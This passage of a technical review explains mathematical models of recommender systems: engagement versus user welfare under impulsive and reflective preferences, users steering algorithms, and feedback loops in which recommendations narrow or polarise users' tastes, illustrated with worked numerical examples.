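A companion theorem gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility. If no content has a moreishness above some limit *a*, and the value of all content lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, then with *W* = 1 the user loses at most

2*b* × (session length in the best feed) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

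Suppose the best feed for her is in the table's first row, with sessions of five items and a utility of 10. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and *v*₀ is 3, she loses at most 1.3 by getting the engagement-maximising feed. If moreishness can go as high as 0.5, this limit rises to 4.1. At 0.9 it is 28.9, more than the 10 she had to lose, so the guarantee is worthless.

This supports ranking by engagement on some services. A library of reference articles of similar quality, with nothing that pulls readers from one to the next, might well meet both conditions. An app that offers everything from lectures to celebrity gossip probably won't, because its content varies so much in both value and moreishness. But a platform can't tell from the theorem whether it meets the conditions, since it observes neither value nor moreishness.

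### What surveys can reveal

To find out, the platform needs information besides behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a sample of users after their sessions and checking how satisfaction varies with session length. They propose using the answers to decide how far to trust engagement rather than to replace it, because surveys yield far less data than logs.

The two feeds with average sessions of 15 items show why this could work. The table uses their formula for a session's expected utility given its length.

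| Items watched in the session | Utility with *q* = 0.8, *p* = 10/11 | Utility with *q* = 14/15, *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 40 |
| 30 | −7.0 | 60 |

On the moreish feed, satisfaction rises a little and then falls steeply, because the average number of wanted items never exceeds 8.3, even in very long sessions. On the other feed, every extra item adds 2.

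More generally, the result depends on which self is more likely to keep watching. If *p* is greater than *q*, very long sessions are mostly overrun, so utility falls with length from some point on. If *q* is greater than *p*, very long sessions mostly reflect lasting interest, so utility eventually rises with length. If the two are equal, half of the extra items in a longer session are wanted on average, so each extra item adds an average of *v*/2 to utility and subtracts *W*. Longer sessions are then better only if *v* is more than 2*W*. When *p* and *q* differ, utility rises at every length if *q* is greater and *v* is more than 2*W*, and falls at every length if *p* is greater and *v* is less than 2*W*.

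A platform could easily read too much into survey results that show users are happier after longer sessions. With *v* = 3, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, people who stay longer are happier at every session length, yet removing the moreishness would raise average utility from 9 to 10. Comparing long sessions with short ones only shows what kind of session tends to run long. To learn whether a design change helped, the platform has to compare survey answers before and after it, or between the two arms of an A/B test. It also has to account for people who have stopped coming, because they don't fill in surveys after sessions. Fewer visitors and longer visits together are a warning sign in themselves.

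Another option is to ask people how much time they wanted to spend. In the moreish feed above, a user answering honestly would say they wanted 5 of the 15 items they watched, and the platform could then work out that *p* is 10/11. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, because someone who never visits has none. In the example where moreish content was also more valuable, users of the best feed still watched an average of 1.2 items more than they wanted.

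Where surveys are too expensive, designers can test how moreish content is by changing the interface. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. This inference relies on the designers correctly understanding how autoplay affects people, which they can't learn from logs alone.

### A choice of items

So far the user has only decided whether to stay, but many services also let her choose among several thumbnails. Adding options makes it more likely that she finds something her considered self values, but also that she finds something her impulsive self can't resist. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten.

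When Kleinberg and colleagues extended their model in this way, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user. They also found an example where it was lower. More choice can make the user's considered self pickier, because it knows how easily the next screen could draw the user in, and the user then watches less and enjoys it more. Maximising engagement can therefore lead a platform to offer too many options or too few.

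The extended model still treats the clips on offer as equally likely to lead anywhere, so it reveals little about what she ends up watching. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model that choice directly in *Recommendation and Temptation*. Each item has an enrichment, its real value to the user, and a temptation, its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something outside the platform.

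Suppose a user weights enrichment and temptation equally, so that each option's score is the average of the two, and she picks the option with the highest score. A documentary has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2, for a score of 6. An action film has 4 and 10, for a score of 7. Scrolling through another app has 1 and 8, for a score of 4.5. If the service offers both films, she picks the action film and gets an enrichment of 4. If it offers only the documentary, she watches that and gets 10. But if the other app's temptation rises to 12 one evening, its score becomes 6.5. She would then choose the app over the documentary and get an enrichment of only 1, so the service does better by offering the action film.

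A service that recommended whatever people most admired would often fail for the same reason. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix disc, returned it unwatched four months later and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. The Quickflix records show a similar gap between what people order and what they watch, but here the other options available each evening partly explain it.

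Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment is long-term benefit, stated preference or something else, and they don't assume that people have two selves. They expect their model to fit YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it, so there is hardly any choice to model. The two-selves model fits X and Instagram better.

### Users who try to teach the algorithm

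In both models, the user responds to what the platform shows her but doesn't try to influence what it shows next. Real users sometimes do, for example by scrolling quickly past a clip they would like to watch because they don't want to be shown more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must think for this to be worthwhile.

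In Shirali's model, the considered self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to go on. The algorithm's objective is to maximise total watching time. It starts with only an estimate of what kind of user it has, and updates that estimate after each response. The model is a game in which users commit to a way of responding and the algorithm then chooses its best reply.

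The simplest version has two kinds of item. Suppose that Ana gets a reward of 10 from a documentary and 8 from a prank clip, but watches a documentary for 4 minutes and a prank clip for 10. If she starts everything she is offered, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will show her only prank clips. It will switch to documentaries only if she still starts all of those but fewer than 40% of the prank clips, so that offering a prank clip yields less than 4 minutes on average.

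Suppose also that most other users love prank clips, so the algorithm begins with those. Ana can accept them and get 8 every time, or she can refuse the first one and get nothing for that step. Refusing reveals what kind of user she is, so she receives documentaries worth 10 from then on. If she values each step at a fraction *g* of the one before, accepting is worth 8/(1 − *g*) and refusing is worth 10*g*/(1 − *g*). Refusing is better only if *g* is above 0.8.

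Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − *g*), which is roughly the number of recommendations ahead that she takes into account. Hers must be longer than 5. In general, it must exceed

(reward of the better item) / (difference between the two rewards)

The horizon would have to exceed 20 if the prank clip were worth 9.5 to her, but only 2 if it were worth 5. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. She loses little on each such clip, but if her horizon is too short, she takes that loss at every recommendation instead of once, as she would if she looked far enough ahead.

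For Shirali, one recommended item includes everything the impulsive self watches after a single decision to start. On an app with autoplay, that could be an hour of clips, so looking five items ahead could mean looking several evenings ahead.

The algorithm in the model also learns much faster than real ones, because it is told in advance how each kind of user behaves. The simple bandit described earlier showed Ben 67 more prank clips after he had stopped clicking on them. If Ana had to refuse 67 clips before the documentaries arrived, the horizon in the same calculation would have to be about 300 recommendations.

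The burden falls unevenly. If enough of the audience shares Ana's taste and would turn down prank clips often enough, the algorithm's best response is to offer documentaries from the start, and she never has to refuse anything. Foresight matters for people whose tastes are too rare to affect what the algorithm recommends first. Shirali notes that the tempting and rewarding items could also stand for popular and niche content. On that reading, people with niche interests have to work for recommendations that others get without effort.

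A button for expressing disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Ana can now press it to tell the algorithm what she wants and, in the meantime, still start just under 40% of the prank clips instead of giving them up entirely. If the nuisance lowers her utility by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.9. Unfortunately, the formula implies that the button helps less with clips that hold her longer, which is where she needs it most. If a prank clip held her for 40 minutes instead of 10, she could start only 10% of them without encouraging the algorithm, and pressing the button would not be worth the same nuisance.

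Shirali assumes that Ana knows her own rewards and that her interests stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. In the evening, the same person may want to hear the singer, and a platform that had learned during the workday to stop recommending those songs altogether would then recommend the wrong music again.

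### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-selves model assumes that items are independent draws from the same distribution throughout a session. Real feeds put the most promising items first, and watching one celebrity clip usually leads to more of them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that order matters little when a session is short compared with the stock of suitable content. Their argument does not cover feeds that adjust to each response within seconds, as the newest feeds can.

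The probability *q* also stays the same however many items the user has watched, although people usually tire gradually. In an alternative version, where each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, the user behaves in much the same way, except that she cuts back in steps as moreishness increases, planning to leave one item earlier each time before she gives up altogether.

A more serious simplification is that the user is never changed by what she watches. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because, in models of addiction, past consumption alters what a person gets from future consumption. They cite evidence that habit formation may be a major cause of overuse. If each evening of watching prank clips made it a little harder to stop the next evening, a platform could raise *p* without changing its content, and a user for whom visiting was sensible in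 January might be making a mistake by visiting in March.

The model also assumes that the user can accurately estimate the total utility of a visit in advance, though she doesn't need to know *p*, *q* and *v* separately. Her utility can fall below zero if this estimate is wrong. If *p* is really 0.95 and she believes it is 0.5, she opens the app expecting a gain of 9 and suffers an average loss of 9. So the model may understate the harm to people who misjudge their own self-control. Embedded clips have a similar effect, because someone who comes across one in a friend's message is already watching before her considered self has decided anything.

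The model does not show how large *p* is on any real platform, which only measurements of real users can establish. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data, especially in high-volume settings, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, *p* is high where people scroll the most, but the model is equally consistent with a *p* close to zero.

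### Which self is right?

The model's most contentious assumption is about ethics more than behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that one could describe a person as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the considered self's preferences as the real ones. When the model totals a user's utility, it leaves out the utility the impulsive self gets from the items it likes.

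The results depend on that choice. In the feed with sessions of 15 items and a utility of zero, the user watches ten unwanted items, each of which lowers her utility by 1. If the pleasure each one gave her at the time counted for 0.5, the session would be worth 5. If it counted for more than 1, the unwanted items would benefit her overall, and the platform would have been right to show her more of them.

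Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person "really" prefers. They argue that economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists study the shell in detail but offer no psychology of the agent inside, whose rationality they take for granted.

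One example comes from a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. Workers chose a free snack to receive a week later, some of them just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those choosing in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices are inconsistent. But this doesn't show that the apple is the right choice. The afternoon workers may have been too swayed by hunger, or the lunchtime workers may have forgotten what hunger is like.

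Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as buying the same electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers, where price gives an objective ranking. They see no such ranking of apples and Mars bars, and it is hard to see one for documentaries and prank clips. They also don't think that asking people how happy they are solves the problem, because the answers depend on what people happen to be thinking about. The same doubt applies to a survey at the end of a session, when the user may be thinking mainly about the time.

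*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers one reply. It defends the reconstruction of preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. This account doesn't require a rational agent inside her. Ana's attitudes don't fit together, because she watches clips she wishes she didn't. But she could remove the conflict either by giving up the clips or by ceasing to mind them, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

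Ana's case is still stronger than the snack example. The workers chose differently at different hours, but nobody reported that they disowned either choice. Ana objects to her own viewing, which makes it a guilty pleasure in Ashton and Franklin's sense. That gives a platform some reason to side with her morning self, provided it has asked her and hasn't just assumed that documentaries are good for people. Whichever self deserves more weight, the model still implies that session length alone can't show how far a user's viewing matches what she wants on reflection. But we can't call every mismatch a loss of welfare, because the reflective self may not always deserve more weight.

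### From overuse to narrow feeds

The model explains why people might spend longer on a platform than they want to and regret it afterwards, but it explains much less about variety. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when a platform mixes several sources at random, the feed's *p*, *q* and *v* are weighted averages of the sources' values. So if two genres have the same *p*, *q* and *v*, the user would stay equally long, and be equally happy, with either one alone or with any mixture of them. She never gets bored with a genre, so neither she nor the platform has any reason to prefer a varied feed for its own sake.

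If the genres differ, the feed can still become narrower than the user would want on reflection. The example in which *v* = 3 + *p* also describes a mixture of two genres: documentaries with a value of 3 and no moreishness, and prank clips with a value of 4 that always hook the viewer. The share of prank clips in the feed is then *p*. The user would be best off with 55% prank clips, but the platform maximises engagement by giving her 94%. It includes the remaining documentaries only because she would stop visiting without them.

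That result depends on all the compulsive content being of one kind. But every genre could have its own compulsive version, such as cliffhanger documentaries, outrage-driven news and football clips that cut off before the goal. The platform could then fill the feed with these without changing the mix of subjects, and the user would lose just as much time. If the most compulsive items came from many genres while the ones she valued came from only one, maximising engagement would make her feed more varied than she wanted.

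Even when 94% of the feed is prank clips, the user in this model can stay away tomorrow, and she does so as soon as she expects visiting to leave her worse off. But she can't keep visiting and get a better mixture. Shirali's horizon is one way to measure how hard it would be to get one. Both models hold her tastes fixed, so neither can describe someone who comes to want the narrow feed because she has been watching it.

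## Mathematical models of tastes that move with the recommendations

Someone who watches prank clips every night may come to prefer them. To see what a recommender could do to such a person, suppose that it offers only two topics, A and B. Let *x* be her taste for A, meaning the share of A she would choose if she picked everything herself, and let *s* be the share of A in her feed. In each round, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what she sees:

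new *x* = *x* + 0.1(*s* − *x*)

The recommender has exact data on her current taste but doesn't model its own effect on it. If *x* starts at 0.55, A is her favourite, so a recommender that shows only the favourite sets *s* to 1, and her taste for A rises to about 0.84 after ten rounds. Someone who starts at 0.45 sees only B, and her taste for A falls to about 0.16. The two users would have chosen nearly the same feed at the start but want nearly opposite feeds after ten rounds. The table compares this rule with three others.

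| What the recommender shows | Taste after ten rounds, starting from 0.55 | Taste after ten rounds, starting from 0.45 | Taste in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the favourite | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 or 0 |
| The favourite in 80% of slots, random topics in the rest | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| Topics in proportion to taste | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 or 0.45 |
| Random topics only | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.5 for both |

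Giving 20% of slots to random topics limits how much the two users' tastes change but doesn't stop them from diverging. Half of each user's random slots still go to their favourite topic, so it fills 90% of their slots overall.

If tastes were fixed, the first rule would still show the first user only A, although she would choose B 45% of the time. The record of what she saw would be the same as if her tastes had narrowed along with her exposure, and the difference would appear only if she could choose for herself.

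Changing tastes also complicate the definition of a trap, which requires a feed narrower than the user would want on reflection. At the start, she would call a feed of only A too narrow. After fifty rounds, her taste for A is above 0.99 and she would hardly object. Her later opinion can't show whether the feed serves her, because the feed helped produce that opinion.

### A learner that changes what it is learning

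A real recommender has to estimate users' tastes from their responses. Lankireddy and colleagues study a contextual bandit that fits one taste vector to a user's whole record, giving her first response the same weight as her latest. This assumes that her taste is fixed, but in their model it moves towards each item the bandit recommends.

The bandit picks each item with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of *a* times its estimated appeal. The number *a* controls exploration: at zero, every item is equally likely, and at very high values the estimated favourite almost always wins. With two unrelated topics whose appeal to the user is *x* and 1 − *x*, accurate estimates would give A a share of

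*s* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(2*x* − 1)))

Lankireddy and colleagues replace the random sequence of recommendations with its average path and find the points where that path can settle. With a single user, the bandit's estimate equals the user's taste at every such point. The bandit can reach an accurate estimate despite wrongly assuming that tastes are fixed, because the user's taste stabilizes and newer responses eventually outweigh older ones. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a recommender has left its users' tastes unchanged.

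The amount of exploration affects where her taste ends up. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is only one resting point, wherever she starts, if

*a* < 2/‖*W*‖²

where ‖*W*‖ is the most that the matrix of item features can stretch a vector. Above that value there may be several. For two unrelated topics ‖*W*‖ is 1, so the threshold is 2. When *a* is 1, a user with a taste of 0.55 gets 52.5% A, slightly less than she would choose, and her taste drifts to 0.5. When *a* is 3, she gets 57.4%, slightly more than she would choose, and her taste drifts up to 0.93. A user who starts at 0.45 ends at 0.07.

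Lankireddy and colleagues also state that every resting point is stable, meaning that a taste close to a resting point will return to it. The two-topic case is a counterexample. When *a* is 3, a taste of exactly 0.5 stays where it is, but any small change moves it towards 0.93 or 0.07.

The threshold is very conservative when items overlap. In one simulation, a third item mixes the two topics, and the theorem guarantees a single resting point only if *a* is below 1. But tastes from three different starting points converged on the same point when *a* was 7, and separated only when it was 8.

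In this model, exploration can determine whether tastes narrow, but more exploration does not preserve users' initial tastes. Below the threshold in the two-topic case, someone who starts with a strong taste for topic A (0.9) ends at 0.5, like everyone else. Live trials would be needed to show whether real users gain from more exploration.

Tastes may also take a very long time to settle. Lankireddy and colleagues assume that a user's sensitivity to recommendations eventually fades in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of recommendations so far. They cite evidence that early experiences shape preferences most. Suppose the user in the first example moves 0.1 of the way towards A in the first round, 0.05 in the second, 0.033 in the third and so on. With a feed of pure A, her taste reaches 0.67 after ten rounds and only 0.89 after a million. If her sensitivity halved every round instead,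 her taste would never get past 0.63. The theorems cover the first pattern but not the second, and even where they apply, reaching the resting point may take longer than any user's lifetime.

### Learning about many users at once

With many users, the bandit represents each person by a list of attributes and predicts tastes from those. Lankireddy and colleagues give two conditions under which it can still learn everyone's tastes correctly. One requires as many independent attributes as users, so a service with a million users would need a million attributes. This in effect gives each person a separate set of parameters.

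The other condition is geometric, and it seems far more practical because a designer can meet it just by adding the number 1 to everyone's list. However, the proof shows only that the condition is compatible with correct learning when all users end up with the same taste, which would leave the bandit no differences between them to learn.

When the attributes are too coarse, a user's description can determine what she comes to like. Lankireddy and colleagues simulated three users, with *a* set to 12. The first two had the attributes (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the third had (0.9, 0.1), her long-run taste matched the first user's, and when she had (0.1, 0.9), it matched the second user's. The bandit treated her like the user whose attributes were closest to hers, and her taste changed accordingly. Huleihel and colleagues had warned that one person's drift can spoil the recommendations of people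 grouped with her. In this model, that drift can also change their tastes, and the people who use the service most have the most influence.

### When disliked content repels

In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, people come to like anything they see often enough. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, instead assume biased assimilation, in which people's tastes move toward content they like and away from content they dislike.

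As in matrix factorisation, a user's liking for an item is the dot product *p*·*q* of their vectors. Here both vectors have length 1, so her liking is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After she sees the item, her new taste is

*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*

rescaled to length 1, where *η* is her sensitivity. If *p*·*q* is positive, this turns her taste towards the item. If it is negative, her taste turns away.

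Suppose *η* is 0.1 and the recommender keeps showing a user an item that starts at 60 degrees to her taste, so her liking for it starts at 0.5. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle by 1.1. After ten showings the angle is 34 degrees and her liking is 0.83, and after twenty her liking is 0.97. A user who starts at 100 degrees, with a mild dislike of −0.17, reaches −0.42 after ten showings of the same item.

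This makes it very easy for a recommender to look successful. A perfect feed would score 1 in every round. For the user who starts at 60 degrees, the recommender's total score is only about 4.5 below perfect, however many rounds there are. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising users' liking is an almost trivial goal in their model. The recommender only has to find one item the user likes slightly and keep repeating it. Its long-run score hardly depends on how well the item suited the user at the start.

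Even a recommender that gives each user the available item closest to their taste causes what Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse, in which users who share a nearest item end up with the same taste. There can be as many clusters of users as there are items, so this isn't necessarily polarisation. But if there are fewer items than users, the variety of tastes falls.

Under biased assimilation, a user's taste changes in the same way whether she sees an item or its exact opposite, because the two minus signs in the formula cancel. If A and B are opposite sides of a political question, a user who leans towards A moves further towards A whichever side she sees. A random mixture of the two would therefore make her just as extreme as a feed of only A. In the two-topic loop at the start of this section, showing her B would have reduced her lean towards A.

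The same effect appears without personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern report that Hązła and colleagues, who first proposed this law of opinion change in 2019, modelled a population in which everyone saw the same randomly chosen content. The population still split into two poles in the long run. If people respond to political content this way, polarisation in an audience does not prove that a personalised feed caused it.

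### Keeping tastes where they started

Dean and Morgenstern then ask whether a recommender could leave its users' tastes roughly unchanged. Showing a user a suitable random mix of items can do this if the right items exist around her taste. Always showing her the item closest to her taste pulls her taste onto that item.

For example, suppose one item is 10 degrees to one side of a user's taste and another is 50 degrees to the other side. Under their law, the two pulls cancel on average if the recommender shows the nearer item 74% of the time and the other 26%. These proportions depend on the angles and on how her taste responds, whereas in the loop with topics A and B the right proportions were the user's own. A designer who assumed the wrong law would therefore choose the wrong mixture.

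The guarantee also requires the user's sensitivity to fade with time, since otherwise each new item would keep shifting her taste. The recommender must also know her initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions for inferring it from her responses, which is difficult because every item that reveals her taste also changes it. If her taste lies outside the range of the available content, no mixture of items can keep it constant.

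One proposed safeguard against manipulation is to keep users' tastes unchanged. This is a reasonable default when nobody has asked the user, but some people want their tastes to change. Someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them would be poorly served by a recommender that preserved the dislike.

### Interests that run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user's interest in each item separately and place no bounds on it. In their simplest version, each showing of an item changes the user's interest *μ* to (1 + *k*)*μ* + *b*. If *k* is positive, interest almost always rises or falls without limit. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest approaches −*b*/*k* with repeated showings. With *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 falls to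 0.35 after ten showings and continues toward zero.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's psychology determines whether repeated exposure to an item makes her interest in it extreme, and that the recommender can only change how quickly this happens. To prevent it, the recommender must limit how often it shows the item.

When responses are partly random, they distinguish two kinds of degeneracy. In strong degeneracy, the user's interest moves ever further from where it started and stays away. In weak degeneracy, the interest eventually exceeds any given distance from its starting point, but may come back. They prove that weak degeneracy follows if there is some level above which the user's interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling.

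They call these conditions mild, and the conditions are so easy to meet that weak degeneracy means little in practice. A user can meet them even if her interest usually falls after a click and so keeps returning to neutral. Her interest can still rise by chance, and if she used the service forever, a long enough run of chance increases would eventually carry it to any level. Such a run is so unlikely that nobody would ever see her tastes become extreme. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people worry about, and its proof requires interest to move outwards on average at both extremes.

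Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. The more interested the user was in an item, the more likely she was to click on it. If she clicked, her interest in the item changed by a small amount specific to that item. If she didn't, it changed by the same amount in the other direction. Within 5,000 steps, every recommender except the one that chose at random had narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to five items.

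In this simulation, better knowledge of the user led to faster narrowing. Narrowing was fastest with a recommender that knew which interests would grow most quickly, which is the kind of knowledge a system planning to change tastes would need. A recommender that knew her current interests perfectly was second, followed by two bandits that had to learn them.

Some random noise in the recommendations sped up the narrowing. A recommender that always picks the user's top five interests may never try an item that would capture her interest faster, and a few random choices help it find one. With more noise, the narrowing slowed again. The effect of exploration therefore depends on how much there is and on how the recommender uses what it finds.

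In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew the amount by which a click changes the user's interest in each item at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. For about half of the items, then, a click makes her less interested, and the condition for strong degeneracy fails. This contradicts their statement that her interest in every item changes without limit. The recommenders narrowed the feed by finding the items whose clicks increased her interest.

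Jiang and colleagues recommend continual exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear too often. Growth at that rate stopped runaway interests under both bandit recommenders and under random choice, but not under either of the two recommenders with perfect knowledge. The constant flow of new items on news and video services may not meet this condition, because Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, and a thousand new prank clips don't add a new category.

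*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent, whereas collaborative filtering works by connecting them. Kalimeris and colleagues' (2021) model of preference amplification includes these connections, using an algorithm similar to matrix factorisation, and lets tastes shift gradually towards the recommended items. According to Lankireddy and colleagues' summary of the results, engagement rises while preferences become less diverse and echo chambers form. The proposed remedy is to train the system towards a fixed point, where its recommendations no longer change users' preferences. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* notes that Kalimeris and colleagues' work covers only recommenders based on matrix factorisation.

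### Boredom and the pull of old tastes

Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, and point out that boredom creates the opposite feedback from that in their model.

In the two-topic example, suppose instead that the user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards whatever she has *not* been seeing, changing by 0.1(1 − *s* − *x*) each round. Her taste for A starts at 0.55, and the recommender again shows only her favourite. After one round of A, her taste for A drops to 0.495, which makes B the favourite. After one round of B, it is back above 0.5. The same rule, which earlier pushed her taste to 0.84, now alternates between the topics, and her taste stays between 0.47 and 0.55.

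The recommender alternates between topics only if it detects boredom immediately. The simple bandit that was slow to detect Ben's boredom would instead recommend one topic for long runs. A user could then have a narrow feed because the algorithm adapted slowly, even though boredom made her want more variety.

Tastes may also return to where they began. Curmei and colleagues (2022) took three models of preference change from psychology, including hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses this idea in a model of opinions. If we ignore the influence of friends, a user's new opinion after a click is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current opinion and the recommended content. If she doesn't click, it is an average of only her original and current opinions.

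Suppose the model is applied to topics A and B with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If a user's taste starts at 0.55 and she clicks only on A, it levels off at 0.70 because her original taste keeps pulling her back. If she then stops clicking, the distance between her taste and 0.55 halves every round and is less than 0.01 after four rounds. Even a feed of only A would therefore do limited and temporary damage to her taste, although it would still deprive her of B.

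Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use the model to ask whether people can protect themselves. A "reactive" user clicks less often whenever she notices that her opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are both far enough from her original view, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run, and the recommendations can then affect her only through friends who keep clicking.

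This strategy requires the user to give up content she would have enjoyed, so it makes sense only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion. She must also remember what she used to think and notice the difference. Shirali's users needed foresight to get a better feed, whereas these users need a good memory and only get less of the feed. The model also assumes that her original opinion never stops influencing her, so she can always recover. If years of watching changed that baseline too, she might not be able to.

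### The range of content on offer

Most of these models take the available content as given, but it can matter as much as the algorithm. In a model by Rossi and colleagues (2021), the recommender offers one user articles from only the two extremes of a topic, and the user's opinion becomes more extreme. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) varies the number of available positions.

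The model is based on apps such as TikTok that play an endless stream of videos. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, and the content takes positions spaced evenly over the same range. If there are only two positions, both are extreme; a third adds a neutral one. Users can like a video, dislike it or do neither. Their opinion affects how long they watch, which in turn affects how much their opinion changes. The recommender uses each user's past reactions and watch time, and each position's popularity among other users.

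In the simulations, content that covered many positions did little to change opinions. When it covered only a few positions, offering neutral content reduced polarisation. Populations that began with neutral opinions were more likely to polarise, while those that were already polarised did not become more so.

The first example suggests why a wide range of items might leave people's tastes where they are. If the recommender has only pure A and pure B, the user at 0.55 gets pure A and reaches 0.84 after ten rounds. If it also has items that are a quarter, a half and three quarters A, and shows the one nearest her taste, she gets the half-and-half item every time. After ten rounds her taste is 0.52, hardly changed, because the item was already close to it. In this case, matching her taste closely does it little harm, even though she sees only one kind of item.

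More content can also make interests grow faster. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, this happened when the recommender knew users' interests perfectly, because a larger pool was more likely to contain something unusually compelling. With bandit algorithms, a larger pool slowed the growth because they had more to explore. Variety protects people in models where tastes move towards content and stop when they reach it, but in Jiang and colleagues' model an interest can keep growing forever.

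Davidson and Ye also found that promoting viral content can reduce polarisation, presumably because people with different opinions then watch some of the same things. This would not help under biased assimilation, where shared content can divide an audience.

### How much depends on the law of taste change

The next table shows ten rounds of the same two feeds for the same user, whose taste for A starts at 0.55. Only the assumption about how her taste changes is different.

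| How her taste changes | Taste after a feed of favourites | Taste after a random feed |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| It moves towards what she sees | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| It moves towards what she sees, but her original taste pulls it back | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| It moves towards what she hasn't been seeing | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In the first three rows, showing only the favourite narrows her exposure, so exposure can narrow even if her taste doesn't move. The second row is the only one where her taste keeps narrowing until only A is left. In the last row, neither her exposure nor her taste narrows for long, because her favourite changes from round to round. Biased assimilation doesn't fit on this scale, but if A and B were opposites, it would make the random feed exactly as harmful to her taste as the feed of favourites.

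Whether exploration helps also depends on how exposure changes people's tastes. Recommending random topics brings people back towards the middle if exposure attracts them, doesn't help if opposing content repels them, and is barely needed if they get bored with what they keep seeing. A platform that adds random content based on one model could therefore be right to do so for music but not for politics.

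More elaborate models can't show which law of how tastes change is right, because each model assumes a law and derives its consequences. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that users' interests are hidden and that studying these feedback loops in practice would require a good proxy for those interests. Clicks alone aren't enough, because a user who is shown only one kind of item can't choose another.

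## Simulations of feedback loops and of recommenders that plan ahead

Researchers can work out the two-topic models by hand, but they need a computer to simulate a service with a hundred users, a thousand items and constant retraining. They write rules for how the simulated users choose, let a recommender learn from those choices and measure how variety changes.

Variety per person can increase while differences between people shrink, or the reverse. Suppose ten people each listen to only one genre, a different one for each person. If a service then gives all ten the same playlist, with one song from every genre, each person hears ten genres instead of one, but everyone hears the same songs. Only variety per person is directly relevant to whether a user is trapped.

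### Retraining on the recommender's own data

Simulations of users whose tastes never change are a good starting point, because the recommender can affect only what those users choose. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 such users. Each item has a fixed value to each user, who on average knows 98% of that value in advance. In each of 100 rounds, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item she hasn't had before. She multiplies each item's known value by a factor that depends on its place in her list, falling from 1 for the first place to 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, and picks the item with the highest result. The tenth item's known value therefore has to be more than six times the first item's for her to choose it over the first.

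Chaney and colleagues tested four ordinary recommenders, which ranked items by popularity, tags, the choices of a user's friends or matrix factorisation. For comparison, they added a random one and an "ideal" one with access to the true values. They either trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the first ten.

Chaney and colleagues' main measure compares two users by dividing the number of items both have chosen by the number either has chosen. Two people with 100 items each and 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway, so Chaney and colleagues subtracted the score the same pair would have under the ideal recommender.

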